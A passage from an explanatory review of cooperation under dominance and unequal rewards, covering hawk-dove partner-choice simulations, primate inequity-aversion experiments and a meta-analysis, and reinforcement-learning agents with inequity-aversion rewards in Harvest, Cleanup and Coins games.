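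Isolated bullies still visit others, play hawk and usually get 1, but they no longer earn anything from hosting. At high f, each individual divides its visits about equally among those it outranks. The lowest-ranked individual would then host about 3.5 visitors per round and earn 1.4 from giving way to them, on top of what it gets from its own visit. A bully without visitors earns at most 1. In the simulations at f = 0.6, the lowest-ranked individual did earn the most, followed by the second lowest.

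### The cycle of rank and isolation

In the third version, the simulation re-ranks individuals every 1,000 rounds by their total payoffs so far. If f is at least 0.4, they begin to move through a cycle.

A host that gives way attracts visitors, and the 0.4 it earns from each one raises its total and its rank. It occasionally plays hawk at home by chance, and it wins more of these fights as its rank rises. Once it earns more by fighting than by giving way, it becomes a bully. Its visitors learn to stay away, its income falls and others overtake it. It then starts losing fights at home, learns to give way again and regains its visitors. Throughout the cycle, it plays hawk on nearly all of its own visits.

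Over a long run, each individual spent about 5% of its time at each of the 20 ranks, so total payoffs evened out. Individuals typically reached the top rank only after being at the bottom, where hosts have the most visitors. Others mostly moved among the middle ranks. The cycles were shorter at higher f because strong individuals turned to bullying sooner.

The table compares the three versions at f = 0.6.

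| | Random meetings | Partner choice, fixed ranks | Partner choice, changing ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings that end in fights | 31% | Very few | About 11% |
| Who earns most | High-ranking bullies | The lowest-ranked | Everyone about the same over time |
| Total payoff | Lowest | Close to that of a full convention | In between |

Changing ranks had no effect without partner choice. Bullies then kept receiving visitors, earned the most and so kept their rank.

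The cycle also depends on the host profiting every time it gives way, which is an unusual feature of the payoffs. Foley and colleagues tested this by subtracting a fixed amount per meeting when they calculated ranks, so that giving way no longer helped a host rise in rank. The cycles disappeared and ranks drifted irregularly, though the host–guest convention still emerged. If losing a resource makes the loser poorer, as it often does, avoidance may protect cooperation without removing anyone from power.

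Bullies can also stay in power longer when individuals change partners slowly. When scores for partners faded at a hundredth of the normal rate, cycles outlasted the full million rounds in 25% of simulations at f = 0.4. Foley and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the rich often keep getting richer even though people can, in principle, change partners.

*Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) presents a model with a similar phase, in which new leaders replace old ones, and another in which one leader stays in power for a long time. Bryden and colleagues point to food storage and weapons as technologies that can let one individual control large quantities of resources. Bullies in Foley and colleagues' model have no such means of keeping their position.

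### What avoidance requires

Visitors in the model lose nothing by avoiding a bully, because everyone can reach everyone else and a host can receive any number of visitors. A visitor who gives way to a bully gets 0.4, while one who plays hawk with a deferential host gets 1. Going elsewhere would therefore still be worthwhile if the extra trip reduced the visitor's payoff by less than 0.6. If the visitor had to search and might end up with nothing, it would need a better than 40% chance of finding a deferential host.

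The convention survived even when individuals learned about partners at a hundred-thousandth of the normal speed, so avoidance doesn't have to be quick. But individuals in the model can go anywhere, whereas distance or hostile neighbours may keep real subordinates from leaving. *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* treats such barriers to migration as one factor in how much leaders can extract from their subordinates.

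Animals provide some evidence that the availability of other partners matters. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (2010) describes cleaner fish, which eat parasites from other fish but prefer to bite their clients' tissue. In the laboratory, where plates of food stood in for clients, cleaners learned to cooperate more with plates that moved away when the cleaners cheated. According to the review, threats to leave should work where other partners are readily available and staying brings no advantage in territory or position. At the time, experiments had not shown whether such threats also influenced how much subordinates help in groups that raise young together.

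*Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* (2017) reports a field experiment in which researchers removed 34 nests and released one low-ranking subordinate from each. Half of these wasps joined other nests or founded new ones with others. In another part of the study, subordinates with more outside options foraged less for their group. These results support the idea that alternatives reduce what a dominant can demand, but they don't show that dominants become isolated, since the dominant wasps still had helpers.

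Individuals must also be able to recognise whom to avoid. Ranks are invisible in Foley and colleagues' model, but visitors can tell hosts apart and learn what each one tends to give them. If they couldn't, their visits would be random again. This knowledge goes out of date when ranks change, which is why fights were more common in the third version than in the second.

Strong hosts are also easier to avoid in the model because they offer nothing that weak hosts lack. In Colnaghi and colleagues' donation game, a strong partner gives more help, so avoiding one would mean giving up that extra help. People sometimes accept such a loss. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, found that people usually preferred a poor but fair partner to a rich but stingy one, especially when wealth was unstable. When two partners were equally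 fair, people typically chose the richer one.

### Pairs who cannot leave each other

With only two individuals, the convention breaks down completely at f = 0.4. The stronger one always outranks its partner, so it plays hawk in both roles, and the weaker one does best to give way in both, which makes the giving one-sided. Their total payoff is the same as under the convention, but the stronger averages 1 and the weaker 0.4, instead of 0.7 each.

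*Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (2022) points out that people who can't switch partners can still withhold help or punish. In the hawk–dove game, however, refusing to give way means fighting. The weaker individual would then get nothing instead of 0.4, so its threat to resist isn't credible.

A weaker partner has a better chance if it sometimes wins. Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019) studied two animals that repeatedly meet over a resource worth 1 in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*. Two doves get half each, and a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. The winner of a fight gets the resource but loses 0.1, and the other animal loses more than 0.1. They set the probability of another round, w, at 0.995, which gives 200 expected rounds, and ran tournaments among 16 strategies.

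One strategy was evolutionarily stable at all three tested costs of losing, meaning that no rival in the tournament could invade a population using it. An animal using it plays tit-for-tat if both animals expect some gain from a fight and its own expected gain is less than half the resource. Otherwise, the stronger animal plays hawk and the weaker gives way. The table shows what two such animals do, depending on how often the stronger one would win.

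| Cost of losing a fight | Both share | They keep fighting | The weaker always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50–64% | 64–82% | Above 82% |
| 0.6 | 50–60% | Never | Above 60% |
| 1.2 | Never | Never | At any inequality |

Sharing survives only when fights do little enough harm for the weaker animal to resist and are evenly matched enough for the stronger one to prefer half the resource. When losing a fight lowers an animal's payoff by 0.2 and the stronger animal wins 70% of fights, neither backs down. The stronger expects 0.57 from a fight, more than its half share, and the weaker expects 0.13, more than the nothing it would get by giving way.

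These outcomes assume that both animals know their relative strength from the start. When they had to learn it by fighting, the most successful learning strategies began aggressively and became more deferential after enough losses. The animals then settled into a stable relationship with few fights.

Sharing can also be more stable when animals don't know their own strength. When no animal knew its strength in advance, a population of Grim players shared in every round, and learners couldn't invade it. A learner that started a fight to test its partner usually lost more from Grim's permanent retaliation than it could gain, even if it was strong. Animals that already knew their strength could invade the same population. Recognising who is stronger can therefore undermine sharing in a pair that can't separate, whereas in Foley and colleagues' larger groups, recognising individual hosts helps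 the others avoid bullies.

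## Monkeys and apes working for unequal rewards

In Foley and colleagues' simulations, dominant individuals became isolated because everyone else could go elsewhere. Most monkeys and apes stay in one group for years, so subordinates have fewer alternatives. They can still refuse to help, and experiments with capuchin monkeys have tested when they do.

### Rank, grooming and meat

Grooming tends to flow from subordinates to dominants in primates with steep hierarchies, and tends to be more balanced in animals with shallow ones, such as female vampire bats. Capuchins are fairly tolerant. De Waal (2000) notes that food and objects pass peacefully between captive adults without the rank differences usual in other primates. Parrish and colleagues cite limited evidence that wild white-faced capuchins match the time they spend grooming each other.

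Animals can return a favour in another form, so a groomer who is not groomed back may still get something in return. Female chimpanzees seem to return gifts of meat by mating with the males who share it. In Taï National Park in Ivory Coast, chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and males do most of the hunting. *Social rank overrides environmental and community fluctuations in determining meat access* puts the females' share of hunting at about 13–15%. Males still give them meat, and Taï females mated more with males who had shared with them. *Wild Chimpanzees Exchange Meat for Sex on a Long-Term Basis* describes the same kind of trade. In the two-forager game, partners can exchange only food, so one who rarely finds it has little to offer in return.

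The chimpanzee that makes the kill usually keeps the largest portion, according to *How chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) share the spoils with collaborators and bystanders*, but many others get some. *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* found that in two Taï groups, taking part in the hunt was the strongest predictor of receiving meat, across ranks, ages and sexes. Lone hunters rarely succeeded, and larger hunting parties succeeded more often, so a hunter who drove helpers away by keeping all the meat would probably catch less.

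Rank matters more among Taï females, because it determines their access to meat. Males who have not hunted find it harder than females to get a share, because hunters tolerate them less. Elsewhere, a high rank may not be enough to take a carcass from its owner. *Variation in hunting behaviour in neighbouring chimpanzee communities in the Budongo forest* describes 13 cases in one Ugandan community in which a chimpanzee held meat near others of higher rank. Harassment made the owner give up the carcass in only two of these cases.

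### Food that one monkey can take

Researchers can't decide who gets the meat in the wild. In *Capuchin cognitive ecology*, de Waal and Davis (2003) controlled how easily one animal could take all the food. They placed two brown capuchins in a large cage. Outside was a tray of four apple slices that was too heavy for either monkey to pull in alone. In some trials the slices were at the two ends of the tray, and in others they were together in the middle, where one monkey could grab them all.

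Six unrelated pairs and five pairs of mothers and adult daughters took part. When the food was together, unrelated subordinates got 20.8% of it, or about 0.8 of a slice per successful pull. When it was far apart, neither monkey got significantly more than the other. Mothers and daughters split the food almost equally even when it was together, and they succeeded 5.1 times as often as unrelated pairs then.

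The subordinates seem to have caused most of the failures. In unrelated pairs, they pulled less often than their dominant partners only when the food was together, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048 in a one-sided test). Success was already lower in the first trial with the food together and stayed lower when the researchers alternated the arrangements. De Waal and Davis conclude that the monkeys anticipated who would get the food, without having to relearn this in the new situation.

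### Who gets the grape

In *Partner’s Behavior, Not Reward Distribution, Determines Success in an Unequal Cooperative Task*, Brosnan, Freeman and de Waal (2006) used a similar tray with a separate reward in front of each of its two handles. In a quarter of trials both rewards were grapes, in another quarter each reward was two apple slices, and in the remaining half one was a grape and the other two apple slices. All the monkeys preferred the grape. They could choose either handle or stay away, so they settled among themselves who got which reward.

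Ten monkeys formed eight unrelated pairs and later three mother–daughter pairs. Each pair had 96 one-minute trials. The table shows how often they pulled the tray in, starting with the pairs that divided the grapes most evenly.

| Pair | Grapes taken by the same monkey in unequal trials | Success with a grape and apple | Success with two grapes | Success with apple only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 53% | 54% | 72% | 59% |
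| H | 58% | 71% | 71% | 61% |
| A | 67% | 18% | 31% | 0% |
| F | 67% | 51% | 56% | 29% |
| B | 73% | 41% | 44% | 12% |
| E | 78% | 26% | 7% | 22% |
| C | 100% | 45% | 53% | 25% |
| D | 100% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Mother–daughter 2 | 55% | 81% | 83% | 89% |
| Mother–daughter 3 | 57% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Mother–daughter 1 | 70% | 56% | 50% | 83% |

Unequal rewards did not reduce cooperation, although Brosnan and colleagues had expected them to. Unrelated pairs did worst when there was no grape. Success differed more between pairs than between reward conditions. In pairs G and H, each monkey got the grape at least a third of the time, and these pairs succeeded in 65% of trials on average. The other six unrelated pairs, in which one monkey took at least two thirds of the grapes, averaged 26%.

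Monkeys that took most of the grapes therefore tended to get less food than those that took turns. Brosnan and colleagues calculated that, over all the trials, the monkey with more grapes in an average unequal pair got about 16 grapes and 9 portions of apple, while its counterpart in a pair that took turns got 33 and 29.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than the averages make it seem. There are 28 ways to choose two pairs from eight, so the two sharing pairs would be the two most successful by chance one time in 28. An exact two-sided test therefore can't give a p-value below 0.07, although Brosnan and colleagues report p < 0.025. Success also didn't fall steadily as one monkey's control increased. In pair C, one monkey took every grape, yet the pair did better than four of the five other dominated pairs. Pair D was classed as completely dominated based on only about two successful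 pulls.

The pairs also differed when the rewards were equal. With a grape for each monkey on the tray, the pairs that took turns succeeded in about 72% of trials and the others in about 32%. Brosnan and colleagues suggest that fair division may give both monkeys a reason to help, or that monkeys that already get on well may both share and cooperate. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not assign monkeys to share or dominate.

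### Equal success for unequal pay

Robinson, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Anything for a cheerio*, found that unequal rewards did little harm to cooperation in a version of the stag hunt. Six pairs of capuchins exchanged tokens for food. If both chose the stag token, one monkey got four cheerios and the other got two. A monkey that chose hare always got one cheerio, and a monkey that chose stag alone got nothing. The monkey that chose second could see its partner's choice first.

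Both monkeys chose stag in 78% of 4,719 trials. The amount a monkey could earn made almost no difference to how often it chose stag. Monkeys choosing first picked stag 87% of the time for two cheerios and 88% for four, while those choosing second picked it 91% of the time for two and 89% for four. The monkeys also scratched themselves, a sign of stress, no more when they had the smaller reward, so their scratching gave no evidence that unequal rewards bothered them.

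Two monkeys choosing independently at those rates would both pick stag about 79% of the time, so these figures don't show much coordination in the usual sense. Robinson and colleagues also found that a partner's choice had no clear effect on what a monkey did. The monkeys may simply have learned that the stag token usually brought more food, which would give them little reason to attend to their partner's rewards.

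The lower-paid monkey could object when it chose second and saw its partner choose stag. It could then switch to hare, giving up one cheerio and leaving the partner with nothing. Lower-paid monkeys hardly ever did this more than better-paid ones. But cheerios may have been too attractive to give up. The same laboratory had found that capuchins who refused other foods when a partner got something better did not refuse cheerios when a partner got more of them.

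Robinson and colleagues therefore repeated the game with banana pellets, which the monkeys liked less. The monkeys completed only 26% of the planned trials, and both partners chose stag in about 40% of those. This time the size of the reward mattered, as monkeys choosing first picked stag 49% of the time for two pellets and 75% for four. Robinson and colleagues suggest this may reflect sensitivity to inequity, but a monkey interested only in its own food would respond the same way, because choosing stag first is worth the risk for two pellets only if the partner is more than 50% likely to follow, and for four pellets only if the partner is more than 25% likely to.

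The three capuchin experiments differ in who decided the division and in what the worse-off monkey could expect.

| Experiment | Who decided which monkey got more | What the worse-off monkey got for cooperating | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Waal and Davis, food together | The monkeys, after pulling | About 0.8 of an apple slice in unrelated pairs | Large fall in unrelated pairs |
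| Brosnan and colleagues, grape and apple | The monkeys, by choosing a handle | Two apple slices | None from unequal rewards, but dominated pairs did worse in every condition |
| Robinson and colleagues, cheerios | The experimenters | Two cheerios | None detected |

Effort may explain part of the contrast, since handing over a token is easier than pulling a heavy tray. The option to refuse is a less likely explanation, because monkeys in the stag hunt could choose hare or stop taking part, as most did when the reward was pellets. Control over the division fits the results better, because a monkey could not blame its partner for the number of cheerios the experimenter handed out, and its partner could not take them away.

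The disadvantage in the stag hunt was also temporary, because Robinson and colleagues switched the payoffs between blocks of five sessions. Each monkey therefore had the higher payoff for half of the experiment. In the dominated capuchin pairs, the same monkey usually did worse throughout. However, the experiments also used different foods and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of control.

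### Refusal and disappointment

Cooperation might fail more easily under dominance if subordinates also dislike getting less than their partners. The best-known evidence that they do comes from an experiment Brosnan and de Waal published in 2003. Two capuchins took turns returning a token to an experimenter in exchange for food. They usually accepted cucumber when both got it, but a monkey that got cucumber while its partner got a grape more often kept the token or refused the food.

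Refusing cucumber when a partner gets a grape looks like disadvantageous inequity aversion, but the monkey may have refused because it had hoped for a grape. In one of the 2003 controls, the experimenter put the grape in an empty cage instead of giving it to a partner, and refusals still rose. Critics suggested that the sight of better food might make cucumber less appealing, or that the partner's grape might lead the monkey to expect one. They also suggested that a monkey that had itself received grapes earlier might resent a return to cucumber.

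Brosnan and de Waal (2014), in *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness*, rejected the idea that merely seeing better food caused the refusals, and argued that animals of many species protest when they get less than a partner. Some later experiments kept the preferred food visible in every condition and still found more refusals when a partner received it, but others found no effect. In a review of the capuchin studies, Schweinfurth and Call (2021) called the evidence mixed.

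A different explanation is that animals are disappointed in the person who feeds them. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) describes how Engelmann and colleagues tested this with chimpanzees in 2017. A chimpanzee always got the worse food, from either a person or a machine, with or without a partner present. It refused more often when a person chose the food, whether or not a partner got the better portion. This fits the explanation, because a chimpanzee has less reason to expect kindness from a machine.

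Even when a refusal does depend on the partner, it differs from rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that rejecting such an offer reduces inequality, whereas a monkey that rejects cucumber increases it because its partner still gets the grape.

### Pooling the refusal experiments

Most of these experiments used few animals, so Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) combined the original data from many of them in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*. They obtained data from 23 of 30 eligible studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. For each trial, they recorded whether a partner got better treatment and whether the animal saw better food than it received.

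They then made three comparisons. The first tested whether animals refused more when a partner did better. The second tested whether they refused more when they saw better food, whether or not a partner got it. The third used only trials with better food in view and tested whether it mattered if a partner received it. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 2 means that the odds of refusing doubled.

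| Animals | Partner treated better | Better food in view | Added effect of the partner getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All species | 1.29 (0.97–1.72) | 1.67 (1.11–2.60) | 1.00 (0.68–1.41) |
| Chimpanzees | 0.93 (0.53–1.67) | 1.73 (0.96–3.40) | 0.92 (0.51–1.89) |
| Capuchins | 1.45 (0.75–2.66) | 2.66 (0.74–10.2) | 1.39 (0.86–2.29) |

With all species combined, only the effect of seeing better food was statistically significant. Once such food was in view, it made no difference on average whether a partner got it. This supports disappointment rather than inequity aversion as the explanation for refusals, but the results for single species are much less certain. The capuchin data are compatible both with a partner having no added effect and with a partner doubling the odds of refusing. Taken separately, the capuchin and chimpanzee results don't establish disappointment either.

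Only one of the seven studies that Ritov and colleagues could not obtain had reported inequity aversion, so the missing studies are unlikely to have changed the overall result. Their choice of experiments matters more. They left out all the research on dogs, which often reports inequity aversion, because it generally uses measures such as how many commands a dog follows rather than a single acceptance or refusal. They also left out tasks in which two animals work together, so their analysis does not test the capuchins' behaviour at the tray.

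In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, Sigmundson, Stribos and colleagues (2021) let macaques in a large enclosure release food by pulling two loops at the same time. When the food was divided unequally, the macaques that got less were more likely to show aggression and stress. They may have been comparing their share with their partner's, but losing the better food to another macaque could upset them even without such a comparison.

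Studies since the meta-analysis have not settled the dispute. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 paper on capuchins, notes that these monkeys have repeatedly been found to reciprocate food sharing, while results on inequity are inconsistent. It suggests that minor details of the experiments or housing may affect whether they react to inequity. Petrova (2026), in *Обезьяны проигнорировали единичные случаи несправедливости*, reports that monkeys ignored isolated unequal treatment and accepted food less tasty than a companion's. An animal that responded only to repeated disadvantage would tolerate occasional bad luck in a good partnership.

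### Bonobos and the machine

The strongest recent evidence for inequity aversion in apes comes from Radovanović and colleagues' two experiments with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the token experiment, both foods were always visible, and a bonobo's partner received either the same food or something better. The researchers added data from an earlier version of the experiment, for a total of nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would hand back the token were 3.25 times as high when both animals got the same food as when the partner got better food.

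Refusals were still rare, at 57 of 1,138 trials in the new data. This experiment also didn't show whether the bonobos were disappointed in the person handing out the food, so the researchers repeated Engelmann's test with a machine. Inequity aversion predicts more refusals whenever a partner gets better food, while disappointment in a person predicts more refusals whenever a person hands out the food.

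Neither prediction fully matched the results. The bonobos refused most often when the machine gave a partner better food, and disappointment in a person can't explain that. But they did not show the same increase in refusals when a person gave the partner better food, although they had in the token experiment. Radovanović and colleagues have no convincing explanation for the difference and describe their support for inequity aversion as cautious.

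The design makes the machine result harder to interpret. Only three bonobos worked with the machine. A fault in the original set-up meant that the researchers had to repeat the no-partner trials with the machine, so all three bonobos had the trials with a partner first. The incomplete original trials gave similar results, but the sample is too small to rule out individual differences between the animals that worked with the machine and those that worked with a person.

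### Failure without a sense of unfairness

When one partner is dominant, cooperation can fail even if the subordinate doesn't care what its partner gets. The clearest case is de Waal and Davis's experiment, in which an unrelated subordinate could expect only about 0.8 of a slice for pulling a heavy tray. In preliminary tests for the 2006 experiment, capuchins would not pull regularly for anything worth less than two apple slices. The slices in the two experiments may have differed in size, but a monkey with a similar minimum would stop pulling whether its partner ate the rest or nobody did.

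Researchers could test this directly by giving the subordinate the same small reward in two conditions, one in which its partner gets more and one in which its partner gets the same. If it pulls equally often in both, its own small reward is enough to explain the failure. Ian Longacre's Emory University thesis, *Do Capuchin Monkeys Display a Sensitivity to Unequal Effort Contributions*, offers some support for this explanation. Longacre found no evidence that capuchins adjusted to how much a partner contributed to a joint task, and their behaviour fitted learning from the food they received themselves.

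A low return can't explain all of the 2006 results, because pairs in which one monkey dominated also did badly when each monkey could have had a grape. Their history together may have mattered. A subordinate that expects trouble near a dominant partner might avoid the tray even when both rewards are good, and it need not judge the division unfair to do so.

Chimpanzees seem to treat some partners differently from others. *Chimpanzees Stole Pineapple 61% of the Time From Friends, 70% From Strangers* (2026) describes an experiment in Uganda in which one chimpanzee could pull a tray of fruit away from another. Agencia SINC's *Los chimpancés roban menos comida a sus amigos que al resto* adds that the animals seem to expect special treatment from those closest to them. Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann (2025), in *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, propose that human ideas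 of fairness evolved from expectations of this kind. If a friend took all the food, an animal with such expectations could stop helping because it had expected better from that friend, without comparing their shares.

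## Reinforcement-learning agents with unequal rewards and abilities

Researchers can build a dislike of inequality into artificial agents and study its effects, whereas they can't directly observe whether a capuchin minds when its partner gets a better reward. These agents use reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and learn to repeat those that bring more reward. Disliking inequality can help agents learn to cooperate when they are all alike, but when some earn more than others for the same behaviour, it can lead the poorer ones to attack partners that are already cooperating.

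### Dilemmas that last hundreds of steps

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player cooperates or defects with a single move. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating and defecting are ways of behaving over many steps, and agents must learn how to do either. They usually move around a grid and earn rewards for picking things up. Three of these games come up repeatedly:

- **Harvest:** Agents eat apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In one version, the chance of regrowth per step is 5% with at least three apples close by, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Stripping a patch pays immediately but destroys it for everyone.
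- **Cleanup:** Apples grow only while a nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples.
- **Coins:** Two agents collect coins of two colours, one for each agent. Any coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but an agent loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour.

These games have no payoff table, so researchers have to test whether they are dilemmas. For Harvest, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, prevented some agents from picking apples where few were left and compared the earnings of these forced cooperators with those of unrestricted agents. An agent could earn more by defecting, but a group of cooperators earned more than a group of defectors.

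### Adding a penalty for inequality

Agents that cared only about their own rewards failed to cooperate in Harvest and Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues therefore changed what the agents were trying to maximise, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999:

**Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)**

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and the sums run over the other N − 1 agents. The first penalty grows as others get further ahead of agent i, so α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion. The second grows as agent i gets further ahead of others, so β measures advantageous inequity aversion.

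Agents in a grid world earn rewards at different moments, so comparing only their latest rewards would make an agent that has just eaten an apple look rich for a single step. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade over time. At each step, an agent's new total is wλ times its old total plus its latest reward, where w is the weight on the next step and λ makes the total fade faster. With w = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a reward loses about 11% of its remaining weight per step.

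The two forms of aversion worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents that disliked being ahead learned to cooperate, with two of them doing much of the cleaning. Nearly all the agents had to share this dislike, because agents without it could exploit those that had it. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked being behind was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. It used a beam to fine agents that took too much. Each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and the group lost much of its reward this way. The benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. This suggests that the penalties helped by making overuse unpleasant at once, long before the apples ran out.

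In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave agents a goal called social value orientation. Each agent divides the others' average reward by its own and converts the ratio into an angle. The angle is 0° if only the agent earns anything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average, and 90° if only the others earn. The agent loses reward in proportion to the distance between this angle and a target. A target of 45° therefore penalises an agent for earning either more or less than the others' average.

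Inequity aversion can backfire even when agents are identical. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found that seven inequity-averse agents in Harvest nearly stopped eating or fired at each other, and their combined return was −1,935. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating altogether.

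### Why the poorer agent attacks a cooperator

Suppose two agents cooperate fully, but one earns 10 and the other earns 5 because it gets less for each apple. If α is 1, the poorer agent loses 1 for every unit it is behind. It could also give up 1 unit of its own reward to destroy 4 of its partner's.

| | Richer agent earns | Poorer agent earns | Poorer agent's penalty | Poorer agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
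| Both cooperate | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Poorer agent attacks | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The attack leaves both agents with less reward, but it raises the poorer agent's score from 0 to 2. With two agents, giving up c units of reward to destroy h units of the other's changes the attacker's score by αh − (1 + α)c, as long as the attacker still has less reward than the other agent. The attack therefore raises the attacker's score whenever h/c is greater than 1 + 1/α. At α = 1, the attacker must destroy more than 2 units for each one it gives up. At α = 5, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, it must destroy more than 1.2, and their fining beam destroys 50 for each unit given up.

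This incentive can be useful among identical agents, because an agent that is ahead in Harvest has probably taken too many apples. The penalty then falls on a defector, who can avoid further penalties by taking fewer. In the example, however, the richer agent is already cooperating and can close the gap only by earning less, which doesn't benefit any agent.

Hughes and colleagues had already produced a simple case of such an attack. They put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and gave the poorer agent a button that removed all the richer agent's remaining apples. Agents that disliked being behind pressed it even though they gained no apples. The researchers said this matched human behaviour that looks irrational, and warned that designers must choose the mix of preferences carefully in games with asymmetric outcomes.

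Social value orientation creates the same incentive. When the agents earn 10 and 5, the poorer one's angle is about 63°, and the attack reduces it to 56°, closer to the target of 45°.

### Measuring agents against their own range

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) try to fix this problem. They call a sequential dilemma asymmetric if two agents have different values of T, R, P or S in at least one state of the game. Each value is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards when it and the others cooperate or defect. Every agent must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, to being exploited, and to alternating between exploiting and being exploited. Each agent must also have a reason to defect, either because T is greater than R or because P is greater than S.

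This definition includes differences that leave incentives unchanged. In the paper's example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has an earlier conviction that adds five years to whatever sentence that prisoner receives. The first prisoner can get 0, 1, 2 or 3 years and the second 5, 6, 7 or 8. Both have the same reasons to cooperate or defect, but if the second defects while the first cooperates, the second gets five years and the first gets three, so comparing their sentences makes the defector look like the victim.

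Demir and colleagues made three changes to inequity aversion and social value orientation.

Each agent scales its running total to between 0 and 1 by subtracting the lowest total it has ever had, then dividing the result by the difference between its highest and lowest totals. Each prisoner then scores 0.67 for mutual cooperation, despite the extra five years. Demir and colleagues use these scaled scores only to compare agents, so the rewards don't change.

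Suppose the two agents' totals in the earlier example have ranged from 0 to 12 and from 0 to 6. When they earn 10 and 5, both score 0.83 and there is no penalty. An attack would lower the richer agent's score to 0.50 and the poorer one's to 0.67. The poorer agent would lose a unit of reward by attacking, and there was no penalty for the attack to remove.

The researchers multiply the penalties by a weight that can differ between agents, so that agents with more advantages or more influence on the environment have a stronger incentive to be fair.

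With local feedback, an agent learns the scaled scores of the agents it can see. For the others, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. The earlier methods gave every agent constant access to everyone's rewards.

### Four unequal games

The researchers tested these changes in two versions of Coins and two of Harvest. In their Harvest games, the beam removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it.

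| Game | Agents | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | One high-reward, one low-reward | A coin is worth 1.5 or 0.5, and losing one to the other agent costs 3 or 1 |
| Coins, unequal effects | One standard, one "spawn-biased" | After the spawn-biased agent takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Five high-reward, five low-reward | An apple is worth 1.5 or 0.5 |
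| Harvest, unequal beams | Five standard, five "wide-zap" | Wide-zap agents' beams cover a larger area |

They compared their methods with three kinds of agents: those with no social goal, those with ordinary inequity aversion, and those with ordinary social value orientation at a target of 45°. They trained each combination ten times, and the published graphs cover five million steps.

| Game | No social goal | Ordinary inequity aversion | Ordinary social value orientation | Modified versions |
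|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Both take any coin, and average return falls to zero | Some cooperation, less from the high-reward agent | Slight improvement | Both take only or mainly their own coins |
| Coins, unequal effects | Both defect, and the spawn-biased agent earns less | More cooperation | Less cooperation than the modified version | More cooperation, learned faster |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Overharvesting, with low-reward agents firing more | Low-reward agents stop moving, and high-reward agents eat the remaining apples | Both types fire equally often, but high-reward agents are out of the game more | Both types cooperate, and the gap in removals disappears |
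| Harvest, unequal beams | Wide-zap agents do more damage | Higher returns than with no social goal, but a wider gap between types | A wider gap than with the modified version | Less aggression and similar results for both types |

The zero return in Coins follows from the rules. If agents take coins of either colour equally often, each coin gives its taker a reward of 1 and has a 50% chance of reducing the other agent's reward by 2, so gains and losses cancel out. They also cancel with unequal rewards, because each agent's gains and losses change by the same factor.

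For Harvest, Demir and colleagues measured peace as the average number of agents in the game, out of five of each type. With unequal rewards, their graphs cover scores from about 3.5 to 5. At 3.5, an average of 1.5 of the five agents are missing, which takes about 12 hits on each agent in a 1,000-step episode. With unequal beams, the graphs extend down to about 2.5, where half the group is missing.

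Sustainability is the average step at which agents eat their apples, and steady eating throughout an episode gives a score of about 500. Under ordinary inequity aversion, high-reward agents had high sustainability, but only because their idle partners left them the apples. One type can therefore have high sustainability even when the agents completely fail to share. With the modified version, sustainability was similar for both types.

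Demir and colleagues think low-reward agents stopped moving because the penalties for falling behind were so large. At their settings, each apple a high-reward agent ate would add about 4 units to the later penalties of an agent that stayed behind it, while a low-reward agent received only 0.5 for eating an apple itself. Eating would still have been a better response than idleness, since it would have narrowed the gap. The agents may have failed to learn this because most of their penalties depended on what others ate.

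Under social value orientation, the difference in peace scores resembles the attack in the worked example. Both types fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting them to reduce the gap in rewards. This fits the incentive, but high-reward agents could also have been hitting each other, since total hits don't show who hit whom.

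### What the scaling can miss

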